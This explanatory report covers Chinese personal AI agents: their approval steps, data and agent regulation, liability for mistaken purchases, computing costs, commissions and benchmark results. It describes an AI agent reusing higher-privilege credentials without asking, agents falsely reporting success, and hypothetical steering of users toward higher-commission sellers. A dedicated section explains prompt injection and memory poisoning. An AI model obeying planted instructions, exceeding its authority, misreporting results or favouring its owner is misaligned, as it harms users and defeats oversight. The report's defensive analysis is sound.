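Most of these entries come from testers and press reports. 3DM and 连冉 are the sources for Xiaowei's confirmation steps, including the one for red packets (gifts of money sent in chats). 每日经济新闻 saw Qwen Go's visible steps in a demonstration. These accounts show what the software did at the time, but they do not bind a company as its terms of service would, and an update can change any of these controls. LightVela is hard to compare with the others because its users set up the agent themselves.

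Nearly all the approvals concern things the agent sends, buys or books. Reading data usually needs only one approval, which the user gives when connecting the source. Xiaodou can therefore build a detailed picture of someone's health, work and movements without further approval.

A visible screen also protects users only while they are watching it. Someone watching Qwen Go compare monitors can stop it before it picks the wrong one, but an errand that runs overnight needs limits that work without supervision.

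### How often to ask

If an agent takes 20 steps to order a gift and the user needs ten seconds to check each one, the checks alone take more than three minutes. Many people could order the gift themselves in that time.

Frequent questions can also make people less careful. In an invented example, one order in 100 contains a mistake, and a user whom the agent asks only once, just before payment, notices 90% of the mistakes. One order in 1,000 then goes wrong. If the agent asks at each of 20 steps, the same user may start tapping "yes" out of habit and properly read only one payment screen in five. They then catch 18% of the mistakes at payment, so about eight orders in 1,000 go wrong. The user would catch a few errors at the earlier steps, but asking more often can still protect them less.

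Asking too rarely is more obviously harmful, since nobody sees the mistake until the parcel arrives. A reasonable compromise is to ask only when a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. The agent could then open a shop's page without approval but would have to ask before messaging the user's boss. Xiaowei roughly follows this rule, and it requires more from the user for a money transfer than for a message. The confirmation must also show the details that could be wrong. A user who sees only the price of a taxi can't notice that it is going to the wrong airport.

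A spending limit is another way to ask the user for approval less often. On 17 June 2026 WeChat Pay introduced an "AI card", which 钛媒体 describes as a separate allowance for the assistant. The user sets the amount, and the agent can complete purchases within it, although the user must still approve key steps by hand. The limit doesn't prevent wrong orders, but it caps the money lost to them. With 200 yuan on the card, a faulty agent could buy ten unwanted 20-yuan cups of tea, but not a laptop. In the June test Xiaowei still left the final payment to the user, so Tencent seems to have built the card mainly for later use.

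In the 虎嗅 essay *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), 王零壹 extends this idea from money to every kind of permission. A user might ask for a flight to Shanghai next week for up to 5,000 yuan. The software would record who gave the permission, how much the agent may spend and when the permission expires. A separate control layer would then check every action against that record. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, it can pass on only the permissions it has. For example, the Qwen app could give SF Express's agent an address for a parcel but not the customer's Taobao history.

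### Consent and sensitive data

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, allows a company to handle personal data if the person consents or if another ground in Article 13 applies, such as carrying out a contract with that person. Consent must be informed and voluntary, and people can withdraw it. Article 6 limits collection to the minimum that the purpose requires.

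The law is stricter about sensitive data, which Article 28 defines as data whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. This includes biometric data, religious beliefs, health, financial accounts, movements and all data about children under 14. A company that relies on consent must get separate consent for such data, so one "I agree" at registration is not enough. Xiaodou's sleep data and location fall into this category, and at least some of the payment records that Xiaowei can search probably do too.

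The minimum access an agent needs is fairly easy to work out for a single errand. An associate professor of law at Wuhan University, writing in 第一财经's *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), gives the example of buying a high-speed train ticket. The agent needs to search, choose a seat, order and pay, but it doesn't need to read chats or open the photo album. The professor also wants users to be able to see what the agent does, withdraw their permission and check a log afterwards.

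Unprompted service fits this test badly. Xiaodou searches messages, documents and health data for things to do, and almost any of that data might be useful. If "being helpful" counts as a purpose, the minimum excludes almost nothing. A stricter reading would give each source its own purpose, such as reading text messages only for parcel notices. Xiaodou would still have been allowed to remind its reviewer about the uncollected parcel, but not to guess at the reviewer's finances from the same messages.

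Much of the data also concerns other people. According to 钛媒体, Xiaowei can find the videos a user's friends have recently liked and sort them by topic. The user can already see those likes, but the friends have not agreed to let software compile them. The law exempts individuals who handle data for personal or family affairs, but it is less clear whether this also covers a company whose model processes the data for them.

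### Rules written for agents

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, the main economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines on agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines treat safety as a minimum requirement for development and call for tools that detect and block improper behaviour by agents and help to recover from it, according to a translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on China.

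Two provisions matter most to a personal agent's user. According to 郑, in *字节Seed单设安全部门*, the user has the right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and to make the final decision, and the agent may not go beyond what the user has authorised. An agent that buys cat food without permission would clearly break both rules. A standing instruction to buy a bag every month is harder to classify, because the user decided once but has no chance to decide again before each order. The same doubt applies to purchases within the AI card's limit.

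The guidelines are a policy document, not a statute. *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a policy briefing, notes that the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 calls for faster work on AI legislation. For now, companies have to combine the guidelines with older laws on data, contracts and competition. In September, version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework added a separate list of agent risks, from design and tool use to memory and shutdown.

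The industry ministry went into more detail about devices on 6 November. Xinhua reports that its notice covers phones, tablets and wearables sold with an agent already installed. Under the notice:

- Manufacturers must have the agent tested with the device before it can get a network access licence, and must assess the risk of fraud.
- Agents on these devices should carry a unique identity code, based on national standards.
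- A manufacturer must report major changes to the device and have it tested again.
- Before upgrading agents on devices already in use, a company needs a plan, an expert assessment and a round of comments.

每日经济新闻 reports the testing and identity rules. The code might help with a problem that app owners raised about screen operation, by letting them tell a registered agent from a criminal's software. The upgrade rule is a problem for a company that finds a security flaw and wants to fix it within hours. The news reports don't mention a faster procedure for urgent repairs.

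By this definition, the notice covers the Doubao phone assistant and Honor's YOYO. It apparently does not cover Xiaodou or Qwen Go when the user downloads them, even though they can do some of the same tasks.

Twenty organisations, including Tencent, Alibaba, its payments affiliate Ant, Douyin and Huawei, launched a voluntary self-discipline pact for agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, People's Daily Online reported on 12 November. The pact covers trust between agents and the infrastructure for connecting them. It brings together the companies that have been blocking each other's agents.

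### Whether the app's owner must agree too

Chinese law does not clearly settle whether an agent needs permission from an app's owner as well as from the user, the question behind the dispute over Doubao's phone assistant. Some lawyers say it needs both, and call this "dual authorisation". The Wuhan professor traces the idea to court rulings on unfair competition from before China had detailed data laws. Those rulings dealt with particular competitors and particular harm. The professor thinks they should not become a general requirement to ask the owners of thousands of apps for permission in advance.

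The professor also relies on the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised in 2025. Article 13 now bars a business from getting another's data through fraud or coercion, or by evading or breaking technical protections. The professor takes this to mean that legality depends on how an agent behaves, and that the agent does not need the platform's consent first.

That reading is plausible, but it gives agent makers only limited freedom. If an app blocks simulated taps and an agent disguises its taps, the app's owner can argue that the agent evaded a technical protection. The professor partly answers this by saying that apps may stop abnormal logins and floods of requests, but should not block a visitor merely for being a machine. A court would still have to decide which kind of block the app had used.

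A foreign ruling offers some support for the professor's side. In August 2026, an American appeals court lifted a preliminary order against Perplexity, whose browser agent shops on Amazon, reasoning that the user was the one visiting Amazon. The professor acknowledges that such a ruling can suggest a direction for Chinese law but does not decide it.

The ministry's November notice, however, suggests that developers' consent may matter, because it encourages them to declare whether they agree to let agents call their apps. Xinhua's summary does not specify what happens if a developer refuses or does not respond.

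### Who answers for a mistaken purchase

The Wuhan professor starts from the Civil Code's rules on human agents. Under these rules, someone who acts in another person's name and within their authority binds that person. If a user asks for a window seat on a flight from Beijing to Hangzhou tomorrow morning and the AI agent books one, the user has bought the ticket just as if they had booked it themselves. The professor stresses that this is an analogy, because the software is not a legal person and cannot owe money.

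The outcome is less certain if the agent books the evening flight. Under the Civil Code, an act beyond an agent's authority normally does not bind the principal unless the principal accepts it. An exception applies when the other side had good reason to believe the agent had authority. The airline could well rely on it, because the order came from the user's own account and looked like any other. The user might then have to pay the airline and try to recover the money from the company that runs the agent.

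That second claim is the least settled part. It would depend on the company's terms, whether the software was faulty and what the user asked for. "Book me something for tomorrow" leaves much more room for argument than a request with a time and a price. 王零壹 considers responsibility the weakest part of China's emerging system for agents and says there is no standard way to divide it.

If the agent asked for confirmation and the user approved a page that clearly showed the evening flight, the company can argue that the user made the final decision. Companies therefore have a legal reason to ask for confirmation often, even when the extra requests make users careless. Under a fair rule, responsibility would depend partly on whether a person could reasonably have noticed the error on that page. Both sides would need the agent's log to prove what the page showed.

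Users can resolve many of an agent's small purchasing mistakes by returning the goods. Chinese consumer law gives online buyers seven days to return most goods without giving a reason, with exceptions for things like fresh food and made-to-order goods. A user could therefore probably return a monitor the agent ordered by mistake, but not a milk tea.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

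Outsiders can also cause an agent's errors deliberately. In prompt injection, someone places text where an agent will read it, such as in a web page, document or message, and the agent treats the text as an instruction.

It works because a language model receives both the user's request and the material it has to read as text. A person who asks an assistant to summarise a letter knows that any demand in the letter comes from its writer, but the model has to infer this and sometimes gets it wrong. Ordinary software rarely has this problem. A shopping app, for example, displays a product description without following instructions in it.

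Ordinary businesses, not only criminals, could try to manipulate an assistant. A shop could add a line to its product page urging AI assistants to recommend it, much as websites have long tried to influence search engines. Each product could pick up such instructions from different sources. Qwen Go reads shop pages and replies from customer service. Xiaodou reads text messages, which anyone with the user's number can send. Xiaowei might encounter an instruction while summarising a group chat, and the Doubao phone assistant might encounter one in any app on the screen.

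郑 names malicious instructions in web pages, documents and emails as a risk for such agents, and cites a list of the ten main dangers that the security group OWASP published in late 2025. The list includes attacks that hijack an agent's goal, misuse its tools or permissions, or poison its memory. Poisoned memory is a particular problem for an assistant like Xiaodou, because a planted sentence that gets into its notes can affect errands weeks after the original message is gone.

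Even a low failure rate matters at this scale. Suppose an agent has a million users and reads 50 pages or messages a day for each of them. If one in 10,000 of these contains a planted instruction and the model obeys one in 100 of those instructions, the agent carries out 50 planted instructions a day. These figures are only illustrative. The launch reports for Xiaodou, Qwen Go and Xiaowei give no measured rate for such attacks.

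Developers can train a model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources and run a second program to look for suspicious text. Both reduce successful attacks, but an attacker can keep rewording the text until it works. It is safer to assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and to limit what it can do.

WeChat's block on opening the payment screen, the server check in Tencent Cloud's sample code, the Doubao phone's policy module and Meta's Sentinel already work this way. They all run outside the model, so even if a planted sentence misleads the model, it cannot make them grant a permission.

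Confirmation steps help too, provided the user sees reliable information. If the model writes the summary that the user approves, a planted instruction could change the summary as well as the order. A card that takes the item, price and address directly from the shop's records is much harder to falsify.

An agent can also exceed its permissions without being attacked. People's Daily Online's *手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026) reports that on 6 November the China Industrial Internet Research Institute listed this among ten risks. In the institute's example, an agent finds credentials with greater powers and uses them to continue its task, without asking the user or leaving an approval record. This resembles the persistence that made Qwen Go useful in the flight claim. A model trained to keep trying may treat a missing permission as another obstacle to overcome, which is another reason to keep the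 limits outside the model.

### ByteDance's safety department

On 13 October 2026 ByteDance's research laboratory, Seed, announced a department dedicated to the safety of its models, called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. "Alignment" means getting a model to act as people intend and within safety limits, and "preparedness" means getting ready for risks that more capable models may bring.

*字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* (杨, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Seed has set up a safety and alignment department, citing an internal email seen by the newspaper The Paper. Yan Lin leads the department and reports to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. The existing Responsible AI team and some members of the Chat team moved into it. The department will write rules for model behaviour, run safety tests, train models to follow the rules, build protective systems and watch for problems after release. The goals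 listed in the email include the safety of agent models and preventing help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Seed gave more detail the next day in a recruitment post, which Reuters reported in *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (AsiaOne, 2026). Seed wants to hire ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, and promises them computing power comparable to that of the teams building its most advanced models. It also plans test environments for agents and says it will seek independent testing. The Paper calls Seed the first leading Chinese AI laboratory with a standalone department for this work. At other Chinese laboratories, this work has mostly been part of company-wide compliance.

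The promise of computing power matters because safety researchers can't test a large model thoroughly without it. But 郑 points out that ByteDance has not said whether the department takes part in release decisions, or whether it can demand more tests or suspend a feature. Without such powers, the department could find that an agent obeys planted instructions and be unable to stop its launch.

Xiaodou opened to invited users six weeks after the announcement. The transferred staff could have tested it in that time, but the new recruits probably arrived too late to do much. ByteDance could show that the department has real influence by publishing what the department tested before Xiaodou moves into the main Doubao app, and what it had the product team change.

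## Paying for the agent: computing costs, subscriptions and commissions

A personal agent uses far more computing power than a chatbot, which can usually answer a question by running its model once or a few times. 申 explains that an agent carrying out a task has to keep reading pages, calling the model and working out the next step, and that the company has to keep a cloud machine running for it.

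The amount of text the model processes also grows faster than the number of steps, because the agent's software sends the record of the errand with every call. On the 60th call, the model may receive the 59 earlier pages along with the new one. If an errand takes twice as many steps, the model processes nearly four times as much text. Companies reduce the cost by caching (storing the results of processing the earlier text), and they charge much less for cached text.

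### The cost of a 52-yuan refund

Tencent publishes its prices per million tokens, so one can estimate the cost of an errand like Qwen Go's price refund. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯发布Hy4 flash* (2026) lists Hy4 flash, a small model released on 16 November, at 0.02 yuan for cached input, 0.5 yuan for new input and 2 yuan for output, and the larger Hy4 at 0.3, 6 and 18 yuan. Tencent recommends flash for everyday jobs, including operating a computer, and Hy4 for long, complex ones, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯混元Hy4 flash发布* (2026).

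The example rests on these assumptions:

- The agent calls the model 60 times.
- The instructions and descriptions of its tools take up 10,000 tokens.
- Each call adds a page of 2,000 tokens and a reply of 300.
- Everything from earlier calls is in the cache.

| | Tokens | Cost on Hy4 flash (yuan) | Cost on Hy4 (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached text from earlier calls | 4,661,000 | 0.093 | 1.398 |
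| New text | 130,000 | 0.065 | 0.780 |
| The model's replies | 18,000 | 0.036 | 0.324 |
| Total | 4,809,000 | 0.194 | 2.502 |

A chat answer with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output would cost about 0.002 yuan on flash, so the errand costs roughly a hundred times as much. That is still less than half a percent of the 52 yuan the tester got back, though on Hy4 the errand would cost about 5% of that amount. Without caching, the errand would cost 2.43 yuan on flash and 29 yuan on Hy4.

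Tencent's measurements are close to the flash estimate. *抢先实测腾讯Hy4 flash，一口气做出黄仁勋MV，比DeepSeek更便宜* (江, 2026) reports an average of about 0.2 yuan per task in Tencent's tests. In a separate blind test, 85 Tencent employees tried 259 work tasks at an average cost of 0.26 yuan each, compared with 1.2 yuan for a DeepSeek model. These were office tasks, so the close match is partly luck. Qwen Go also runs on Alibaba's technology, and a list price is not the company's computing cost. Tencent gave flash away until the end of November, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯混元发布Hy4 flash，单任务成本降至Hy4二十分之一*.

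Failed claims matter more than these uncertainties. If only one claim in 20 succeeded, each success would cost 3.9 yuan on flash but 50 yuan on Hy4, nearly the whole refund. Checking for price drops every day would cost about 71 yuan a year on flash, more than the tester recovered.

The cloud machine adds to the cost. Suppose, using an invented price, that a cloud phone costs 0.3 yuan an hour. A 20-minute errand would add 0.1 yuan, but leaving the phone on for 30 days would cost 216 yuan. A company can save most of that by pausing idle machines. It can also turn a recurring check into a small program, as Qwen Go did for the concert tickets.

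The bank Citi expects this kind of work to increase demand for CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run browsers and apps while other chips run the model. According to 申, Citi forecast in October that the global CPU market would grow from $29 billion in 2025 to $300 billion in 2030, partly because of personal agents.

### What users pay

Xiaodou has a free tier and three paid plans, according to 凤凰网科技:

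| Plan | Per month (yuan) | Per year (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68 | 688 |
| Enhanced | 200 | 2,048 |
| Premium | 500 | 5,088 |

Paying by the year saves about 15% on each plan. Invited testers also get some free use, and more if they invite friends. At the prices in the example, the standard plan's 68 yuan would pay for the tokens of about 350 errands on a model like flash, but only 27 on one like Hy4, so ByteDance has a strong reason to send simple requests to a cheap model. A user who recovered 52 yuan every month would still be 16 yuan short of the plan's price, so the plan also has to save them time to be worth paying for.

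Qwen Go's calls to businesses are free, but Alibaba charges for membership. An ITBear headline on 11 November gave a starting price of 9.9 yuan for the first month. This is an introductory offer, so it is a poor guide to what members pay later.

What Tencent will charge is less clear. In *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), an account of Tencent's November earnings call, executives discuss charging merchants for Xiaowei's help but do not mention a fee for users. Xiaowei therefore seems likely to be free for users, though Tencent has not promised this. Press coverage of LightVela does not make clear whether its users pay, but someone has to pay for the model they choose and the server that keeps their agent running.

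### Tencent's AI losses

Tencent spends far more on its new AI products than it earns from them. In the third quarter of 2026, its adjusted operating profit, which leaves out certain non-cash and investment items, was 68.1 billion yuan. Without the new AI products it would have been 83.3 billion, a difference of 15.2 billion, as 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) calculates. In the previous quarter, the products reduced profit by a little over 10 billion.

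These figures cover more than personal agents. In its results announcement, Tencent defines the new AI products as mainly the Hy models, the chatbot Yuanbao, the programming tool CodeBuddy, the office agent WorkBuddy and Xiaowei. Only Xiaowei is a personal agent, and Tencent does not report how much of the loss came from it.

Most of the loss also comes from research. According to 卫夕指北's comparison of gross profit, which deducts the cost of providing services but not research or marketing, the new AI products reduced gross profit by only about 2 billion yuan. Research spending across the company rose 42% from a year earlier to 32.4 billion yuan. Dividing the 15.2 billion yuan loss by the number of tasks users ran would therefore greatly overstate the cost of running one more task.

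Tencent expects Xiaowei to be fairly cheap to run. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said on the call that even if Xiaowei opened to all 1.4 billion WeChat users, it would cost less per quarter than Yuanbao did earlier in the year. The cost per user is hard to estimate without a figure for Yuanbao. 卫夕指北 attributes the low cost to WeLM's small size. Lau added that phones could later do some of the computing.

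Part of the saving comes from Xiaowei doing less. Lau acknowledged that it was weaker than Muse and said this was deliberate. Tencent wants to offer everyone an adequate assistant first and improve it as computing becomes more efficient. Lau expects Xiaowei to match Muse in 12 to 18 months. 降噪NoNoise (2026) is more critical, writing in *腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy* that cost, permissions and privacy are still holding Xiaowei back.

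### WorkBuddy and the cost of heavy use

By early November, WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users and used more than 100 trillion tokens a day, according to *马化腾称WorkBuddy是国内最大AI应用 腾讯市值却创今年新低* (乐天, 2026). That is about 10 million tokens per user per day, roughly as many as two refund claims in the example above. Usage probably varies widely, because a few people running long jobs can use far more than everyone else.

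(Tencent announced another total of 100 trillion on 2 December, which is easy to confuse with this one. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯混元Hy4系列单日调用量破100万亿* (2026) explains that it counts one day's use of the Hy4 models, wherever people used them. WorkBuddy also runs other companies' models.)

Lau said that WorkBuddy's annualized revenue, based on the previous seven days, was more than 500 million dollars. At that rate, WorkBuddy earns a little under one yuan a day per daily user. At list prices, 10 million tokens would cost 0.40 yuan on flash and 5.20 yuan on Hy4, if they were divided between cached text, new text and replies as in the refund example. So WorkBuddy could make or lose money on the same amount of work, depending on the model.

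卫夕指北 cautions that the revenue figure comes from seven days around the release of Hy4 and the end of a free offer, when sales may have been unusually high. It adds that the figure is gross revenue, and Tencent has to pay other companies for some of the models. Three minutes before the call, ByteDance reported more than 8 million daily users for Doubao Work and over 2 billion yuan in annualised revenue from business customers. 降噪NoNoise warns that the two companies may calculate their figures differently.

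Tencent also lets WorkBuddy users buy more tokens. Lau said that some spend as much as 40,000 yuan a month. Charging by use protects Tencent from losing money on customers who run an agent all day, but it would suit a personal agent less well. An employer can compare the bill with the work done, while someone claiming 70 yuan from an airline doesn't know in advance how many attempts it will take and might pay even if the claim fails.

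### Chips, data centres and the American rule

Much of the money goes on equipment. Tencent's capital spending reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, up from 13 billion a year earlier. 新华财经's *腾讯第三季度股东应占盈利636亿元 称WorkBuddy已成为中国使用量最高AI产品* (2026) reports that free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was negative 69.1 billion yuan. Without advance payments for computing power, it would have been positive 16.9 billion.

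Alibaba spent about 67.7 billion yuan on capital investment in the second quarter, 75% more than a year earlier, according to 北京商报. Tencent spent 52.8 billion in the same quarter. Alibaba's AI cloud and computing services brought in about 48.4 billion, up 45%. Both companies rent computing power to other businesses, so these sums are even less useful than Tencent's AI losses for estimating the cost of personal agents.

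In November the United States made some of this computing power harder to obtain with a new rule that limits Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips through rented time in data centres abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing export limits, according to BIS (2026).

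*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that since 19 November suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among several linked data centres.

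Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies there.

Tencent says the rule will delay new models but not the services it already runs. Lau called it regrettable and said it had set back everyone in China. Model training will suffer, so Tencent's next version may take longer. Tencent had been releasing a major version about every two months, so investors had expected the next around the turn of the year, according to 卫夕指北. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said the company could run finished models efficiently on a surprisingly small number of Chinese chips. Tencent is also withdrawing from some computing contracts it had prepaid.

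This account is plausible, because training needs many chips working closely together, whereas a company can spread users' requests across smaller groups. But Tencent was also speaking to worried investors. If agents become popular, handling requests will take many more chips, and the efficiency Mitchell described will have to keep improving. 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports that Tencent's investment in computing will continue until 2028 and that Lau predicts Chinese suppliers will catch up.

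### Advertising and commissions

Morgan Stanley forecasts that consumer AI in China, a category broader than personal agents, could bring in about 300 billion yuan by 2030 and perhaps 1.6 trillion by 2040, as 申 reports. The bank expects most of the money to come from advertising and sales commissions. Subscriptions alone would probably not raise that much, since 300 billion yuan a year would require about 368 million subscribers paying 68 yuan a month.

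A commission can cover the computing cost of a purchase. At a hypothetical rate of 1%, a 20-yuan milk tea would bring in 0.2 yuan, about the cost of the example errand on flash, and a 4,500-yuan fridge would bring in 45 yuan. A refund claim earns no commission, however much computing it takes. If commissions pay for the agents, companies will have more reason to improve how they shop than how they handle claims, even though people may need more help with claims.

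Tencent plans to charge merchants and service providers a matching fee when agents deal with each other, Lau said on the call. When Xiaowei orders through a mini program, the business that runs the program might pay Tencent this fee. WeChat brings in several hundred billion yuan a year, and Lau said another 10% or 20% would be considerable. Tencent expects to know within 6 to 12 months whether AI can add that much.

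Advertising is harder to combine with an agent, because people browse less when an agent shops for them. An analyst from the bank UBS had asked Tencent in the previous quarter what would happen if satisfied users stopped looking at advertisements. Businesses could pay for a place among the agent's suggestions, but a user who asks for the best fridge expects advice and can't easily tell whether a shop has paid to appear. China's E-Commerce Law requires platforms to label products as advertisements when sellers have paid for a higher position in search results. It is less clear how this applies to an agent that recommends one product in a conversation.

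### When a marketplace's own agent looks for the best price

Alibaba owns both Qwen Go and Taobao. 申 sees this as an advantage, because Alibaba can follow a request through to an order and may turn more requests into sales. Owning both also creates a conflict of interest, because Qwen Go's user wants to pay as little as possible, while Taobao earns money from the shops that sell to that user.

In a hypothetical example, two Taobao shops sell the same fridge. One charges 4,400 yuan and pays Taobao 1%, or 44 yuan. The other charges 4,500 yuan and pays 4%, or 180 yuan, because it also buys promotion. If Qwen Go recommends the second shop, the user pays 100 yuan more and Alibaba earns 136 yuan more. Developers who train the agent to increase Taobao's revenue could unintentionally teach it to favor the second shop.

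The usual reply is that companies earn more from honest advice in the long run, because people who trust an agent will use it for more purchases. Bank of America similarly expects agents to increase online activity overall by making it easier to get things done and buy things. In the fridge example, suppose a loyal user is worth 1,000 yuan to Alibaba in future income. Steering that user to the more expensive shop pays only if it has less than a 13.6% chance of driving them away.

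This argument is strongest when users can find out that an agent has misled them. Someone who sees the same fridge for 100 yuan less the next day may stop using Qwen Go. But most people won't check, since they use an agent to avoid comparing prices themselves. The need to keep users' trust therefore gives Alibaba a good reason to avoid obvious bias, but a weaker one to avoid costing users small amounts that nobody notices.

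An agent can also favour the company that owns it by searching only that company's marketplaces. In Alibaba's fridge example, the agent compares shops on Taobao, and Xiaodou's price alerts cover only Douyin's shop. Either agent could accurately report the lowest price it found while another marketplace sold the same product for less. Users can allow for this if the agent names the marketplaces it searched.

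The refund is some evidence for the optimistic view, because Qwen Go got a user 52 yuan back on a purchase from Taobao, which Alibaba also owns. It is unclear whether Taobao or the seller paid. If Taobao paid and earns 3% on sales, the user would have to spend about 1,730 yuan more there for Taobao to recover the money. That is not much for a regular customer, and the story was also good publicity. But Taobao had already promised such refunds, so the agent only helped the user claim one. A stronger test would be whether Qwen Go looks for refunds unprompted once millions of people can use it, when the refunds would cost far more in total.

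The flight claim involved less of a conflict because the compensation was for another company's late flight. A company with no marketplace would have less reason to make its agent favour one shop over another, but it would still need an income. Subscriptions reduce the pressure to promote particular sellers, but once a user has paid a fixed monthly fee, every further attempt at a claim costs the company money. The company could save money by having the agent give up after one refusal, and the user might never learn that a second message would have worked.

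## Testing whether the agents work and who uses them

When an agent pursues a user's claim against an airline and gets nothing, the user can't tell whether the agent gave up too early or the claim was hopeless. Finding out requires testing the agent on many errands, with success defined in advance.

A task should count as a success only if the agent gets the right result and keeps to the user's limits, such as a price or a deadline. The agent must also do nothing the user hasn't approved, even if it encounters a planted instruction to do so, and take less of the user's time and attention than doing the task by hand. An agent that finds a fridge for 4,400 yuan and orders it without asking has failed, even though it would pass a test that checked only the order.

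The fourth condition determines how reliable an agent has to be. Suppose a job takes ten minutes by hand, and instructing the agent and answering its questions takes two. If a failure takes the user another 15 minutes to fix, the agent has to succeed more than 47% of the time to save time on average. If a failure takes an hour to fix, because the user has to return a wrong order, the agent has to succeed more than 87% of the time.

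A failure also does much less harm if the agent reports it than if the agent reports success. A user who knows that no table is booked can phone another restaurant, but a user with a false confirmation doesn't find out until they arrive.

### How errors build up

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step errand about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), assuming the steps are independent and it can't correct mistakes. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete the errand about 82% of the time.

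Checking helps more when the agent notices more of its mistakes. Suppose it gets 95% of steps right on the first attempt, notices 80% of its mistakes, and gets 95% of those steps right on a second attempt. Each step then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the errand about 79% of the time, with the same underlying model.

This only works for mistakes that the agent can notice and undo. For example, it can empty a shopping basket but can't unsend a message. Mistakes also aren't really independent. An agent that has misread a page will often misread it again, so extra attempts achieve little. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (Zhou, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the number of steps Alibaba's Qwen-UI-Agent could take in MobileWorld was doubled from 50 to 100, its success rate rose from 82.1% to 85.5%, or four more tasks out of 117.

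Learning to check seems to help more. After the same team trained the model by trial and error on computer tasks, the share of runs in which it checked its work at least once rose by 14.7%. The share of supposedly finished tasks that were actually wrong fell by 11.2%. In one example, the earlier version counted the charts in a file and declared the job done, although the chart was empty. The retrained version reopened the file, saw the problem and fixed it. (The training changed other habits too, so checking may not explain the whole improvement.)

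### What the simulated tests found

Researchers usually test phone agents on simulated apps, because they can reset the apps after each attempt and check the database to see whether an order exists. *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes GMA, one of the more relevant tests for a personal agent. The team, from Tsinghua University and Alibaba, adapted seven apps from open-source projects, including a food delivery service, a shop and a travel agency. The agent sees only screenshots, can take up to 150 steps, and can ask a simulated user questions.

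GMA has 300 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest need a single operation. The 20 hardest, which the team calls realistic, spread the necessary information over four to seven apps and leave part of the request unclear. In a typical one, the agent has to use a group chat poll to work out what kind of product people want, find the budget in an email, compare products in the shop and add the delivery to a calendar.

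Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max did best overall, with 67% of tasks fully correct. It completed 93% of the easiest tasks, 53% of those that required carrying information between apps, and 10% of the realistic ones. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-pro did best on the realistic tasks, with 20%. There were only 20 of these, so it completed four and Qwen completed two, a difference too small to rank the two models reliably. Every model failed at least 16 of the 20, which is more informative than the ranking.

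Zhu and colleagues also award partial credit, and by that measure Qwen3.8-Max scored 38% on the realistic tasks. Partial credit helps developers find where an agent goes wrong, but it can overstate how useful the agent is to the user, since someone with a hotel room in Dali and no flight may be worse off than someone with neither.

The software around the model made a large difference to how many tasks the agent completed. An older model, Qwen3.7-Plus, completed 43% of all tasks when it could see only its latest screenshot, and 54% when the team added a running list of what the user wanted and what the agent had already done. Two products built on the same model could therefore perform quite differently.

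### Live phones and real accounts

Zhou and colleagues built MobileWorld-Real to test agents on physical phones with working accounts. It has 409 tasks in 104 apps, mostly from everyday Chinese phone use such as shopping, local services and finance. The agents encounter pop-ups and login checks as a customer would.

The table compares its results with those of two simulated tests, in percent of tasks completed. (Zhu and colleagues ran GMA, and Zhou and colleagues report the other two.)

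| Model | MobileWorld (simulated) | MobileWorld-Real (live) | GMA, all tasks (simulated) | GMA, realistic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent (Alibaba) | 82.1 | 92.2 | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | – | – | 67.3 | 10 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro (ByteDance) | 73.2 | 88.7 | 62.0 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 70.1 | 85.4 | 62.7 | 10 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus (Alibaba) | 62.3 | 72.7 | 49.3 | 0 |

These scores are from July and August 2026, and newer models would probably do better. Alibaba staff worked on both GMA and MobileWorld-Real, and Alibaba models came first in both. But the team kept the MobileWorld-Real tasks out of its training data, and ByteDance's lead on the realistic GMA tasks suggests that GMA's tasks were not simply chosen to suit Qwen.

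All four models with both scores did better on live phones than on MobileWorld, but the tasks are different, so this doesn't mean real apps are easier. Comparing models shows the difference between the tests more clearly. GUI-Owl-1.5, a model specialised in operating screens, was 12 points behind the general model Kimi K2.6 on MobileWorld and 30 points behind on the live phones. Researchers at the phone maker Xiaomi, who built their own live test, similarly warn in *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) that high scores on public tests don't reliably predict how an agent will do on a real phone.

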